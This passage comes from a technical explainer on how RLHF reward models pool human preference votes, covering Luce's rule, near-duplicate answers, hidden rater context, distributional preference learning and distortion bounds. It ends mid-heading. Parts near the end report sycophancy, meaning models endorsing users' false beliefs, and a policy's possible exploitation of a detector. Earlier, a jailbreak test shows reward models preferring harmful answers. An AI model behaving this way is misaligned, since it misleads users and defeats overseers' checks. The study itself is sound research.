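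Economists' tests of Luce's condition have also performed poorly. McFadden and two colleagues proposed the first formal tests in 1977, but later researchers found them biased. Later tests mostly compare estimates made with and without one of the options. According to Seshadri and Ugander, simulations showed that these tests often reject data that satisfies the condition, even in very large samples, and often accept data that doesn't.

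Many small experiments, typically with three items, report violations of IIA, and near-copies aren't the only cause. An option can gain votes when a new one makes it look like a compromise. It can also gain votes from a decoy, a new option that is clearly worse than it but not clearly worse than its rival. A slightly worse paraphrase of an answer might take votes from the original, or it might act as a decoy and win the original more votes. So one fixed correction may not work for all sets of options.

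### Splitting the majority's vote

Xu and colleagues work out what happens when a developer fits Luce's rule to choices that violate it. In their model there are two types of answer and two types of people. Each person wants an answer of their own type and doesn't care which one. Suppose 60% of people favor type 1, and the menu has two type-1 answers and one type-2 answer. The majority splits evenly, so the answers get 30%, 30% and 40% of the choices. Luce's rule can match these shares exactly, but only by giving type 2 the higher reward:

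$$r_2 - r_1 = \log\frac{0.4}{0.3} = \log\frac{4}{3} = 0.29$$

If the same people choose between one answer of each type, type 1 comes out ahead by $\log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41$.

For the general case, let $p$ be the share of people who favor type 1, let $q$ be the share of type-1 answers among those the reference policy writes, and let each menu have $K$ answers from that policy. Type 2 gets the higher reward if

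$$p < \frac{q - q^K}{1 - q^K - (1-q)^K}$$

The right-hand side is the average share of type-1 answers on menus that contain both types. Raters who chose at random would pick type 1 at that rate, so if they pick it less often, the fit treats this as a preference for type 2. In their simulations, Xu and colleagues used a reference policy that wrote type-1 answers 80% of the time. The formula then gives these thresholds:

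| Answers on each menu | Support that type 1 needs to get the higher reward |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 60% |
| 4 | 66% |
| 9 | 77% |

A 60% majority therefore wins with pairs, ties with menus of three and loses with menus of four. This happens because the reference policy writes the majority's preferred type of answer too often. If it wrote both types equally often, the threshold for winning would be 50% for every menu size.

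In the simulations with larger menus, the policies trained with two-stage RLHF and DPO both produced type-2 answers almost every time, partly because the paper's objective weakens the KL penalty as the amount of data grows. With a fixed penalty, the policy changes less, but the change can still be large. At $\beta = 0.1$, a reward gap of 0.29 multiplies the odds of a type-2 answer by about 18.

The paper also has an experiment with real text, using the prompt "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" The answers came from GPT-3.5, which tended to be brief, and GPT-4, which gave more information. GPT-4 also played the raters. Xu and colleagues instructed it to choose a concise answer 30% of the time and otherwise to choose as someone trying to learn more about the question. They then trained two reward models from PaLM 2 XXS, a small Google language model, on 800 menus each. Each menu for the first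 model had one answer from each source, and each menu for the second had one from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4.

The simulated raters chose a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time, whether they were choosing from two answers or four. On 1,000 test pairs, the reward model trained on pairs predicted the raters' choice about 70% of the time, and it nearly always gave the GPT-4 answer the higher score. The model trained on menus of four was right less than 50% of the time, worse than guessing, and tended to give the GPT-3.5 answer the higher score.

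If 30% of raters choose a brief answer over an informative one, Luce's condition implies that only 12.5% should choose it over three near-duplicate informative answers. In fact about 30% still did, and a Luce model can fit that share only by giving the brief answer a higher score than the pairwise choices imply.

The failure can therefore happen in a real network, but the experiment was close to a worst case. It used one prompt (the paper reports similar results for others), two sharply different kinds of answer, and a fixed three-to-one imbalance. It can't show how often ordinary menus split a majority badly enough to reverse a reward.

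### Do pairs solve it?

Xu and colleagues concede that the flaw is "not pronounced" in the usual pipeline, where developers fit a reward to pairwise votes and then train the policy on it. They worry that it makes RLHF fragile when developers change the format of the questions or the training method. They suggest that developers who ask people to choose among more than two answers could convert each choice into several pairwise ones, but warn that this may have flaws of its own.

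Whether the conversion helps depends on what the raters recorded. Take the menu with two type-1 answers and one type-2 answer again, and suppose that people rank answers they like equally in random order:

| What raters report | How the developer fits it | Fitted preference for type 1 over type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Better of two | Bradley–Terry | 60% |
| Best of three | Luce's rule | 43% |
| Best of three | Split into pairs | 43% |
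| Full ranking of three | Plackett–Luce | 67% |
| Full ranking of three | Split into pairs | 60% |

Suppose two of three answers are near-duplicates (type 1) and the third is different (type 2). Splitting a best-of-three choice into pairs still favors the type-2 answer, because a vote for it becomes two wins over type 1, while a vote for a type-1 answer becomes only one win over type 2. Full rankings correct this imbalance, because a person who prefers type 1 also ranks the second type-1 answer above the type-2 answer. The four-way choices that Ziegler and colleagues collected for GPT-2 were therefore exposed to this problem. The InstructGPT rankings, which Ouyang and colleagues split into pairs, were much less exposed.

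Some methods fail even on pairs. *Inclusive learning* aims for a policy that reflects the mix of preferences in the population, so in this example it should write type-1 answers 60% of the time. It has no separate reward, and instead puts the policy's own probabilities into Luce's rule. With 60% support for type 1, the fit makes each type-1 answer 1.5 times as probable as each type-2 answer. If there are 10 ways to write a type-1 answer and $M$ ways to write a type-2 answer, the total probability of type 1 is

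$$\frac{15}{15 + M}$$

This is 60% when $M = 10$, 13% when $M = 100$ and 1.5% when $M = 1{,}000$. Xu and colleagues prove that a form of SLiC, which also compares the policy's raw probabilities, fails in the same way. DPO avoids this failure on pairs because it measures each answer's probability relative to the reference policy, which has already divided its probability among the phrasings.

There are many more ways to phrase a thousand-word answer than a ten-word one. Xu and colleagues therefore expect inclusive learning and SLiC to favor long answers even when most people prefer short ones, but they didn't test this prediction.

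### Nested and mixed logit

Economists have had repairs for the bus problem for decades. *Nested bandits* (2022) credits McFadden with introducing the *nested logit* model to solve it. The analyst sorts the options into groups called nests and lets the noise be correlated within each nest. The probability of choosing something from nest $g$ is

$$P(g) = \frac{\left(\sum_{j \in g} e^{u_j/\eta}\right)^{\eta}}{\sum_h \left(\sum_{j \in h} e^{u_j/\eta}\right)^{\eta}}$$

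where $\eta$ lies between 0 and 1, and a lower value means a stronger correlation. If both buses are in one nest, the car is in another, and all three are equally attractive, the share of drivers is $1/(1 + 2^\eta)$. This is 33% at $\eta = 1$, which is Luce's rule, 41% at $\eta = 0.5$, and close to 50% when $\eta$ is near zero.

The analyst has to specify the nests. *Learning Structure in Nested Logit Models* (2020) searches for them in the data, but it deals with fixed sets of options, and a policy keeps writing new answers. *Behavioral Foundations of Nested Stochastic Choice and Nested Logit* (2021) points out two more limits. Luce's condition still holds between options in the same nest, and any two options are treated as either similar or not. Paraphrases vary in how similar they are, so nests would describe them crudely.

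*Why Customer Choice Models Matter* (2026) explains *mixed logit*, which averages the logit formula over a distribution of customers with different coefficients. Suppose half of the commuters favor the car over any bus by 99 to 1, and the other half favor any bus over the car by the same odds. Each person follows Luce's rule, but adding a second bus reduces the share of drivers only from 50% to 49%.

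*MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) applies mixed logit to preference training with a version of DPO that learns a distribution for how strongly people prefer one answer to another. It improved overall alignment performance by 11.2 points on a 2.8-billion-parameter language model, and the gains were largest where preferences seemed to vary most. But variation in strength alone doesn't solve the bus problem. If three answers have equal scores, each still gets a third of the choices, however strong or weak the preferences are. Published nested-logit reward models are hard to find.

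The correlated probit that Cherapanamjeri and colleagues study is a more flexible repair because each pair of options can have its own correlation. It needs data on best-of-three choices, which mislead a model based on Luce's rule. They tested it by using one person's ranking of four items to predict which of two others that person would prefer. On simulated data where the population was evenly split on each pair but tastes were strongly correlated, it predicted correctly 79% of the time, compared with 50% for logit.

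The gains on real data were small. The correlated model scored 68% against logit's 66% on one set of sushi rankings, and about the same as logit on jokes and films. When fitted to pairs instead, it usually did worse than logit, and on simulated data it found correlations that weren't there. The paper doesn't test it on language-model answers, where it would be harder to use because the number of correlations grows with the square of the number of answers and most answers appear in the data only once.

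### When a third option reverses the reward

Comparing answers in pairs prevents two copies of an answer from splitting a majority's votes. But a reward fitted to those comparisons can still depend on which other answers the developer included, which violates Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Of the five people choosing a color in the earlier example, three like blue best and two like red best. If everyone ranks green last and votes on every pair, blue gets 8 votes, red 7 and green none, so blue has a higher reward than red. If the two who like red best instead rank green second, above blue, then blue drops to 6 votes and red stays at 7. Red now has a higher reward than blue, even though nobody has changed their mind about blue and red.

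The *Jackpot!* experiment compared results with and without green as an option. Without green, the fitted reward puts blue ahead of red by 0.41. When green is included and the two red fans rank it second, the best fit puts red ahead by 0.31, so adding green switched the RLHF policy from "blue" to "red". The maximal-lottery policy kept writing "blue".

The paper concludes that maximal-lottery methods satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives, though only in a probabilistic sense. In its color example, blue beats both other colors by majority, so any method that always picks a Condorcet winner would have passed the test. The result is different when majorities form a cycle. With three equal groups, the lottery picks A, B and C with probability one third each. If C is removed, the lottery always picks A and never B, because two thirds of people prefer A to B.

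### Near-duplicates in pairwise data

The third option doesn't have to be new. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that copying an existing answer can change which one gets the highest reward. Their proof uses a population of three groups and three answers, here called X, Y and Z. The table shows how often each answer wins, and adds up its win rates with a comparison against itself counted as half a win:

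| Answer | Against X | Against Y | Against Z | Total | Total after copying Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | 64% | 45% | **1.59** | 2.04 |
| Y | 36% | 50% | 64% | 1.50 | **2.14** |
| Z | 55% | 36% | 50% | 1.41 | 1.91 |

Y usually beats Z, and X usually loses to Z. Adding a second copy of Z therefore raises Y's average win rate relative to X's. Because the fitted rewards follow the average win rates, Y replaces X as the answer with the highest reward, even though the copy adds no information about people's preferences.

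The effect can also occur without a cycle of majorities like the one in this example. In the earlier A, B, C example, B gets the highest reward although a majority prefers A to both rivals. Adding two paraphrases of A moves A ahead of B if raters compare all pairs equally often. A developer could cause this by accident, and Procaccia and colleagues note that someone could also do it on purpose.

They call a training method *robust to approximate clones* if adding a sufficiently close copy of an answer barely changes any existing reward and gives the copy nearly the same reward as the original. Ordinary Bradley–Terry training fails this test. Their repair is to give each answer $y$ a weight $w(y)$, equal to the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to $y$ than to any other answer in the data. The loss becomes

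$$-\sum_{y,\,y'} w(y)\,w(y')\,p(y,y')\,\log\sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_y w(y)\,r(y)^2$$

where $p(y,y')$ is the share of raters who prefer $y$ to $y'$, and the last term keeps the rewards finite.

In their example, answers at three corners of a square have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. When they add a new answer right beside the third, the third's weight drops to 0.025 and the new one gets 0.395. The other two weights hardly change, at 0.34 and 0.24. The new answer takes its weight mostly from the one it nearly duplicates, so the pair has about as much influence as the original had alone. With these weights, the fitted rewards follow a *weighted* average win rate. If X, Y and Z each represent a third of the space, Z and its copy get a sixth each, and X still ranks first.

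The proof assumes that similar answers have similar utilities for every rater, and that there are enough votes on every pair. Procaccia and colleagues also tested the method on data in which each answer appeared in only one comparison. They used GPT-4o mini to write descriptions of Paris and to simulate three kinds of rater, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With standard training, descriptions about romance had the highest average reward, but those about art overtook them when the data included extra near-copies. With the weighted loss, the averages stayed roughly the same with or without the near-copies.

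The method depends on how the developer measures distance between answers. In the Paris experiment, a separate model converted each description into an embedding, which is a list of numbers, and the distances between embeddings determined the weights. Halpern and colleagues observe that the guarantee holds only relative to the chosen distance measure, so the developer must still decide when two answers count as close, even though finding duplicates is no longer necessary.

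That decision can be difficult. Adding the word "not" may barely change an answer's embedding, yet it can turn good medical advice into bad. The two versions would then share a weight as if they were paraphrases. A garbled answer may get a large weight just because its embedding is far from all the others.

Under maximal lotteries, adding exact copies of an answer leaves the total probability of the answer and its copies unchanged, and this requires no measure of distance between answers. Halpern and colleagues note that a near-copy can still affect the lottery, however close it is. If 51% of people prefer a paraphrase to the answer that previously won, the lottery moves all its probability to the paraphrase. This matters little if the two answers really are interchangeable.

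It isn't clear how much damage near-duplicates do in practice. Procaccia and colleagues say that their experiment doesn't show how common near-duplicates are, and that ordinary descriptions of Paris may not divide so neatly into food, art and romance. The effect also depends on disagreement among raters. If they all ranked the answers in the same order, adding paraphrases would not change which answer has the highest average win rate.

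## Pooling raters who disagree

Adding near-copies of an answer can change which answer a pairwise reward ranks first, but only if raters disagree. The standard loss treats that disagreement as random noise around a utility that everyone shares, so it pools all the votes and ignores who cast them. If raters want different things, the fitted reward is a compromise between their utilities.

### How much raters disagree

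InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A second group of raters, who took no screening test and whose votes OpenAI did not use for training, agreed 77.3% of the time. Agreement seems to be lower in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues had GPT-3.5 judge pairs from the dataset by the same criterion as the original raters, and it matched their votes 63% of the time. They describe this as similar to how often Anthropic's researchers agreed with the company's raters.

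These rates don't show why people disagree. Two goldfish raters chosen at random would agree $0.75^2 + 0.25^2 = 62.5\%$ of the time if every rater picks poem A three times out of four. They would agree equally often if three quarters of raters always pick A and the rest always pick B. To distinguish these cases, a developer has to ask the same people again. Raters with fixed tastes would always repeat their vote, but noisy raters would repeat it only 62.5% of the time.

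An average agreement rate can also hide large differences between pairs. Raters would agree 72.6% of the time if they split 84 to 16 on every pair, or if they were unanimous on 45% of pairs and evenly divided on the rest.

The test of InstructGPT's reward models on held-out raters suggests that the groups of raters were similar, but the test would not detect a difference in taste that divided every group the same way. Some disagreements seem to last. Halpern and colleagues cite several studies in which people's ideas of correct behavior differ with their background and culture.

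### Hidden context and the Pell Grant

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't an input to the reward model. The rater's identity is one example. Others are the instructions the rater was following, the day of the week, and momentary errors of judgment. If $u(y,z)$ is the utility of answer $y$ in context $z$, and there are no ties, the share of votes for $y$ over $y'$ is

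$$p(y,y') = P_z\big(u(y,z) > u(y',z)\big)$$

Thurstone's Case V is a special case, in which the hidden context is a separate normal error for each answer.

Their main example is a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions. The company asks users whether they prefer answers that mention the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users come from high-income families. Mentioning the grant wastes a little of their time, which costs them 1 unit of utility, but it gains each low-income user 10 units. (The two utilities are invented.) The average effect is positive:

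$$0.8 \times (-1) + 0.2 \times 10 = +1.2$$

If all users vote for what suits them, 20% vote for mentioning the grant. The fitted reward gap is then

$$\log\frac{0.2}{0.8} = -1.39$$

so the reward model prefers answers that leave the grant out. With a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference policy that mentions the grant half the time, the trained policy would mention it about once in a million answers. The votes would be the same if low-income students gained 1,000 units.

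Noisy votes can carry a little information about how much people care. Suppose each user chooses by the logistic curve applied to their own utilities. High-income users then vote for the grant 27% of the time and low-income users nearly always do, so the grant gets 41.5% of the vote overall. The fitted gap shrinks to −0.34, which still has the wrong sign. But if mentioning the grant lowered high-income users' utility by only 0.1 units, they would vote almost at random, and the gap would be +0.32. Without noise, the gap would be −1.39 in both cases.

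### When pooling gives the right order

Hidden context makes an answer's utility deviate from its average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that pooling orders answers correctly by average utility if these deviations are independent across answers and all follow the same distribution, which must also satisfy a mild condition that normal and uniform noise both meet. Slips of attention might meet these requirements. The Pell Grant example doesn't, because leaving out the grant has the same utility for everyone, while the utility of mentioning it is 2.2 units below its average for most users and 8.8 units above it for the rest.

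The theorem supports averaging when raters mostly want the same thing and differ by chance. Halpern and colleagues note that standard methods have worked well on tasks where raters largely agree. A developer may also want a single policy even when people differ. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, mention cases where a broadly accepted notion of truth or safety matters more than individual preferences.

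The Pell Grant example might suggest that pooling fails only when the majority is wrong about average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues give a counterexample with three answers:

| Answer | Utility | Average utility | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 for 60% of people, 0 for the rest | **6.0** | 0.57 |
| B | 3 for 90% of people, 1 for the rest | 2.8 | **0.60** |
| C | 2 for everyone | 2.0 | 0.33 |

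Everyone who values A at 10 values B at 3. In every pair, most raters prefer the answer with the higher average utility. But the fitted rewards rank the answers by Borda score, so B comes first.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, work out whose views the pooled fit discounts. They assume that each rater's utility is a weighted sum of an answer's features, that raters choose by the logistic curve, and that the feature differences between compared answers follow a normal distribution. If $\theta_i$ is the list of rater $i$'s weights, the fitted weights are proportional to

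$$\mathbb{E}_i\big[v_i\,\theta_i\big]$$

where $v_i$ is the average variance of that rater's votes. A vote that could go either way has a variance of 0.25, and one that is 99% certain has a variance of about 0.01. So the more decisive a rater is, the more the fit scales down their weights.

Raters with extremely strong preferences still influence the fit, although Aouad and colleagues conclude that it ignores them. As a very decisive rater's weights grow, $v_i$ falls in proportion and the two effects cancel, so very decisive raters all have about the same influence. If one rater's utility gaps have a standard deviation of 1, another rater with the same tastes but gaps ten times as large has about 1.9 times as much influence. Making the gaps a hundred times as large adds almost nothing more.

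A vote may still carry too little information, because it doesn't show how much a person gains or loses. In another of their examples, 70% of people gain 1 unit from an answer and 30% lose a much larger amount. The 70% are only mildly in favor, but their votes for the answer make up 51% of all votes cast, so it gets the higher fitted reward no matter how much the others lose.

Their remedy, the *sign estimator*, looks for the reward function that agrees with the most votes, regardless of the size of the reward gaps. It assumes that disagreement is *symmetric*, meaning that raters' utilities are as likely to deviate from the average in one direction as the other. Votes then split evenly between two answers with the same average utility, and otherwise the majority favors the answer with the higher average. With simulated raters modeled on real people, whose disagreements weren't necessarily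 symmetric, the estimator disagreed with the average preference on 8% of pairs, compared with 12% for the standard loss. It would not help in the Pell Grant example, where disagreement is far from symmetric and most users vote against the better answer.

### Why comparisons can't always reveal the average

No training method can solve the problem in general. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, even with unlimited comparisons, no method always ranks answers by average utility. Suppose answer A is worth 0 to everyone, and consider two possible populations:

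| Population | Value of B to half the people | Value of B to the other half | Average value of B | Votes for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3 | −1 | +1 | 50% |
| 2 | +1 | −3 | −1 | 50% |

On average, B is better than A in population 1 and worse in population 2, but the two populations produce identical votes. Any method that uses only the votes must rank A and B the same way in both, so it is wrong about at least one of them.

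Logistic noise would separate these two populations, because B would get 61% of the votes in the first and 39% in the second. But Halpern and colleagues explain that other populations remain indistinguishable under any nonlinear link function. Suppose a fifth of people choose B 90% of the time and the rest choose A 60% of the time. The votes split evenly, but B is better by 0.11 on average. If we swap the two answers, the votes still split evenly, but A is better by the same amount.

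Knowing which type of user cast each vote would help, but the developer would still have to decide how to combine the types' utilities. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted average gives an ordering that doesn't depend on details the comparisons don't determine. For example, each type's utilities have an arbitrary zero point, so we can't determine from comparisons which type is worst off. Weighting each person equally is the natural choice, and any other weighting would need a justification.

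A pooled reward can favor compromise answers over ones that users value more on average. Suppose a third of users value long summaries at 4 and short ones at 0, another third have the opposite preference, and the rest value both at 0. Everyone values medium-length summaries at 1. Long and short summaries each average 1.33, but the pooled reward ranks medium ones first. With logistic noise, the effect is tiny. Raters prefer a medium summary to a short one 50.3% of the time, so the reward gap is only 0.013. Without noise, they would prefer the medium one 67% of the time, and the gap would be 0.69.

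Shirali and colleagues used a Pew survey of 5,101 people on how likely they were to consider an electric car, and estimated utilities separately for Republicans, Democrats and everyone else. The four responses ran from "very likely" to "not at all likely". The third response had the highest Borda score, although it was only the second or third choice in each group, while "not at all likely" had the highest average utility. The two rules can therefore disagree about real opinions, but the respondents were describing their own plans, not choosing an answer for a chatbot to give everyone.

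### Learning a distribution instead of a score

If comparisons can't reveal the average, they may at least reveal where people disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues developed *distributional preference learning* (DPL), which gives each answer a distribution of possible utilities instead of one score. In one version the network outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$ for each answer, and

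$$P(y \succ y') = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(y)-\mu(y')}{\sqrt{s(y)^2+s(y')^2}}\right)$$

This is Thurstone's general law with zero correlation, except that the spread now represents differences between hidden contexts. A *categorical* version instead assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced utility values, so the distribution can, for example, have two peaks.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested DPL on HH-RLHF, whose raters compared some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. A reward model trained on both kinds of vote isn't given the criterion behind each one. In the original data, it could infer the criterion from the prompt, because most prompts in the harmlessness part were attempts to provoke harmful answers. They therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion.

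They trained reward models from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and tested them on 187 *jailbreak* prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. Each prompt came with one safe and one harmful answer. They also measured how often each model agreed with human raters about which of two answers was more helpful.

| Reward model | Training labels | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
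|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| DPL, mean and spread | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| The same, risk-averse | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| DPL, categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, risk-averse | Both | **13.4%** | 66.2% |

The model trained only on harmlessness almost always chose the safe answer, but it was no better than chance at judging helpfulness. The model trained on mixed labels was a useful judge of helpfulness, but it preferred the harmful answer on a quarter of the prompts.

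DPL on its own made this worse. The improvement came from *risk aversion*, which scores each answer by the 1st percentile of its utility distribution instead of the mean. For a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, this is about $\mu - 2.33s$. Harmful answers have a large standard deviation because they look good by one criterion and bad by the other. A harmful answer with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2 scores −2.7, while a safe answer with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 scores −0.2.

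In the categorical version, risk aversion reduced harmful choices from the standard model's 47 to 25, while accuracy on helpfulness was two points lower. This is promising, but the researchers created the hidden context deliberately and tested only how the reward models ranked existing answers, without training a policy. If a developer has recorded which criterion each rater used, training a separate reward model for each criterion would be more direct.

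DPL also gives a measure of how much hidden context matters. This is the share of the variation in utility that comes from differences between answers:

$$r^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(y)]}{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(y)] + \mathbb{E}[s(y)^2]}$$

The version with a mean and spread gave 0.89 for helpfulness labels, 0.77 for harmlessness labels and 0.53 for the mixture. The categorical version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both versions detected the mixing without information about the criteria. But 0.53 was the result for the mixture in the first version and for harmlessness labels alone in the second, so the number is useful only for comparing datasets under the same version.

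Risk aversion suits jailbreaks, where the worst outcome is what matters, but it would give the wrong answer for the Pell Grant. Even if DPL learned the true utilities, the worst outcome is −1 for mentioning the grant and 0 for leaving it out, so a risk-averse score would also rank leaving it out higher.

### How much welfare can pooling lose?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, put bounds on the harm. They assume that each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each person chooses by their own Bradley–Terry model:

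$$P(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(k\,[u(y)-u(y')]\big)$$

A larger $k$ means choices follow utilities more reliably. The *distortion* of a training method is the highest average utility any allowed policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 2 means the method might lose half the achievable utility.

If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

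$$D(k) = \frac{k}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-k}}{1-e^{-k}}$$

even with unlimited people. Nash learning, which trains a policy that no other policy beats by majority, achieves exactly this guarantee. Without a KL penalty, RLHF's distortion is at most $D(k)^2$, but for large $k$ it is at least about $k$, or twice that of Nash learning. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in this model.

| $k$ | How often a person picks an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 | Distortion of Nash learning | Upper bound for RLHF without a KL penalty |
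|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The proof that some loss is unavoidable uses a small minority with strong preferences. Suppose $k = 5$ and 2.5% of people value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0. Everyone else values the special answer at 0 and all the others at 0.01. The majority is nearly indifferent, so it votes against the special answer only 51% of the time, while the minority nearly always votes for it. The votes on every pair split evenly, so no method can identify the special answer, even though its average utility is 2.5 times that of any other.

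RLHF can do much worse under a KL penalty, with distortion that can grow exponentially with $k$. For example, take $k = 10$ and suppose almost everyone values A at 0.1, B at 0 and C at 1, while one person in 5,000 values B at 1 and both A and C at 0. In comparisons with C, A wins about 2.2 votes in 10,000 and B about 2.5, because the few people who prefer B nearly always vote for it. If raters hardly ever compare A with B directly, B gets a higher reward than A, although A's average utility is 500 times as high. This is harmful only if the policy can't simply switch to C. When the reference policy almost never produces C, the penalty keeps the new policy from producing it too, so training shifts probability from A to B.

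That example is contrived, because raters would have to compare A and B with C more than 20,000 times as often as they compare A with B. The exponential result depends on such a mismatch between the answers raters compare and the answers the reference policy writes. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the two match, which is closer to the usual practice, where the policy writes the answers that raters compare.

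Nash learning keeps the same guarantee regardless of which pairs raters compare or how far the policy may move from the reference. This is an advantage, but the guarantee covers only the worst case. With two answers and no KL penalty, Nash learning always picks the answer the majority prefers, so it too would leave out the Pell Grant.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, measured the loss using people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person for training and calculated welfare from held-out ratings. For the worst-served group, Nash learning had an average distortion of 1.28, so that group got roughly 78% of the utility of its own best fixed choice. A method given each person's group memberships reduced the distortion to 1.08. The losses were modest even for this group, though four coffees can't represent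 all the answers a chatbot might give.

Brodkey and colleagues also prove that the distortion for a group approaches 1 when nearly all its members share a favorite answer that the policy is allowed to produce. This applies to policies that no alternative beats by much within the group, such as those from Nash learning. The result makes the case for pooling raters who mostly agree more precise.

### Should strong preferences count for more?

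Weighing how much people care seems appealing in the Pell Grant example, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Suppose 5% of users gain 30 units of utility when a chatbot endorses a conspiracy theory, while everyone else loses 1. The average effect is +0.55, so a policy that maximized average utility would endorse the theory. The pooled reward would be higher for not endorsing it, for the same reason that it is higher for leaving out the grant.

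Average utility also requires a common unit for everyone's preferences. In Gölz and colleagues' model, $k$ is the same for everyone, so the only sign of a strong preference is consistent voting. If some raters are more careful than others, a careful rater with mild preferences looks the same as a careless rater with strong ones.

Asking people directly how much they care would give them a reason to exaggerate. Even with ordinary comparisons, people can sometimes get a result they prefer by misreporting their preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the fitted reward inherits this well-known weakness from Borda voting.

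In the example where 60% of people value A at 10, those people rank A first, B second and C last, but B gets the highest reward, with a Borda score of 0.60 against A's 0.57. A's supporters can change this by lying only about B and C. If just over a sixth of them say they prefer C to B, B's score falls below A's and A gets the highest reward.

A contractor who rates answers for an hourly wage has little reason to do this. Users who rate a product they rely on have more at stake, especially if they belong to an organized group, but they would need some idea of how other people vote. The Pell Grant example involves such users, since the company collects its votes from customers.

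### Errors that raters share

Independent mistakes tend to cancel as votes accumulate. If most raters make the same mistake, however, more votes only reinforce it in the reward model, and high agreement among raters can hide it.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) studies one such mistake. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to endorse a user's beliefs even when they are wrong. Raters might encourage it because agreement seems kinder, or because they share the user's misconception.

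Suppose a user says that goldfish have a three-second memory, which is a myth, and the reference policy agrees 30% of the time. If raters prefer agreement over correction 55% of the time, the reward gap is only 0.20. With $\beta = 1$, training raises agreement to 34%. With $\beta = 0.1$, it rises to 76%, so a small error shared among raters becomes the policy's usual answer. If the reference policy had almost never agreed with the myth, the same reward gap would have had little effect.

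A policy can write many agreeing and many correcting answers to a prompt. Shapira and colleagues show that when the penalty is strong, sycophancy on a prompt increases if the agreeing answers have a higher average reward than the correcting ones. If the preferences fit a Bradley–Terry model, this happens when the average log odds in favor of agreeing answers are positive. Training can therefore reduce sycophancy even when agreement wins most comparisons. For example, if agreement wins 55% of the votes on each of nine pairs but only 5% on a tenth, the average is negative. With a weak penalty, a few agreeing answers with very high scores can outweigh the rest.

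Shapira and colleagues measured how common the problem is by adding a user's false belief to factual questions. For each prompt, they had a language model write 64 answers that endorsed the belief and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The answers that endorsed the belief had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts.

Shapira and colleagues then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers increased sycophancy on prompts where the reward favored agreement and reduced it on the others. This is good evidence that the reward determines the direction of the change. It is weaker evidence that raters caused the problem, because a reward model may also favor agreement when it can't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. Shapira and colleagues cite more direct evidence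 about raters from earlier work by Sharma and colleagues, which found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities.

Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, since that person is likely to share the misconceptions in the prompt. Using separate raters might reduce the bias, but this is a conjecture. They also derive the smallest change to the trained policy that keeps sycophancy from rising above its level in the reference policy. This change amounts to subtracting a penalty from the reward of answers that endorse a false belief. Applying it requires a reliable way to detect both false beliefs and agreement with them, and the policy may learn to exploit any errors in the detector.

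## Learning separate preferences from different raters

Pooled votes can produce a policy that serves some users badly, as with the low-income students in the Pell Grant example. To serve these users better, a developer first needs data on how raters differ, which one vote per rater often doesn't provide.

### What one vote per rater can't reveal

Suppose raters compare a short answer with a long one, and the votes split evenly. At least three populations could produce this result:

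| Population | Votes for the long answer | Same vote if asked again | Would call it a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone leans one way or the other at random each time | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half strongly prefer long answers, half strongly prefer short ones | 50% | 91% | 0% |
| Everyone thinks the answers are equal and picks one at random | 50% | 50% | 100% |

In the second population each rater has a utility gap of 3 and picks their favorite 95% of the time. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous votes without a tie option can't distinguish these cases. Repeat votes reveal a lasting split, as in the goldfish example, and allowing ties reveals indifference. They measure the lasting part of the disagreement as the rate at which two different raters disagree minus the rate at which one rater disagrees with their own earlier vote. This is 50%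 − 9%, or 41 points, in the second population and zero in the other two.

The distinction matters because a developer should average out random noise but might want to personalize for a lasting split. However, the method works one question at a time, and the main simulation used 512 anonymous votes per question. The method also assumes that a repeated vote is a fresh judgment, but people may remember what they chose before.

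### Two votes, or a choice of three

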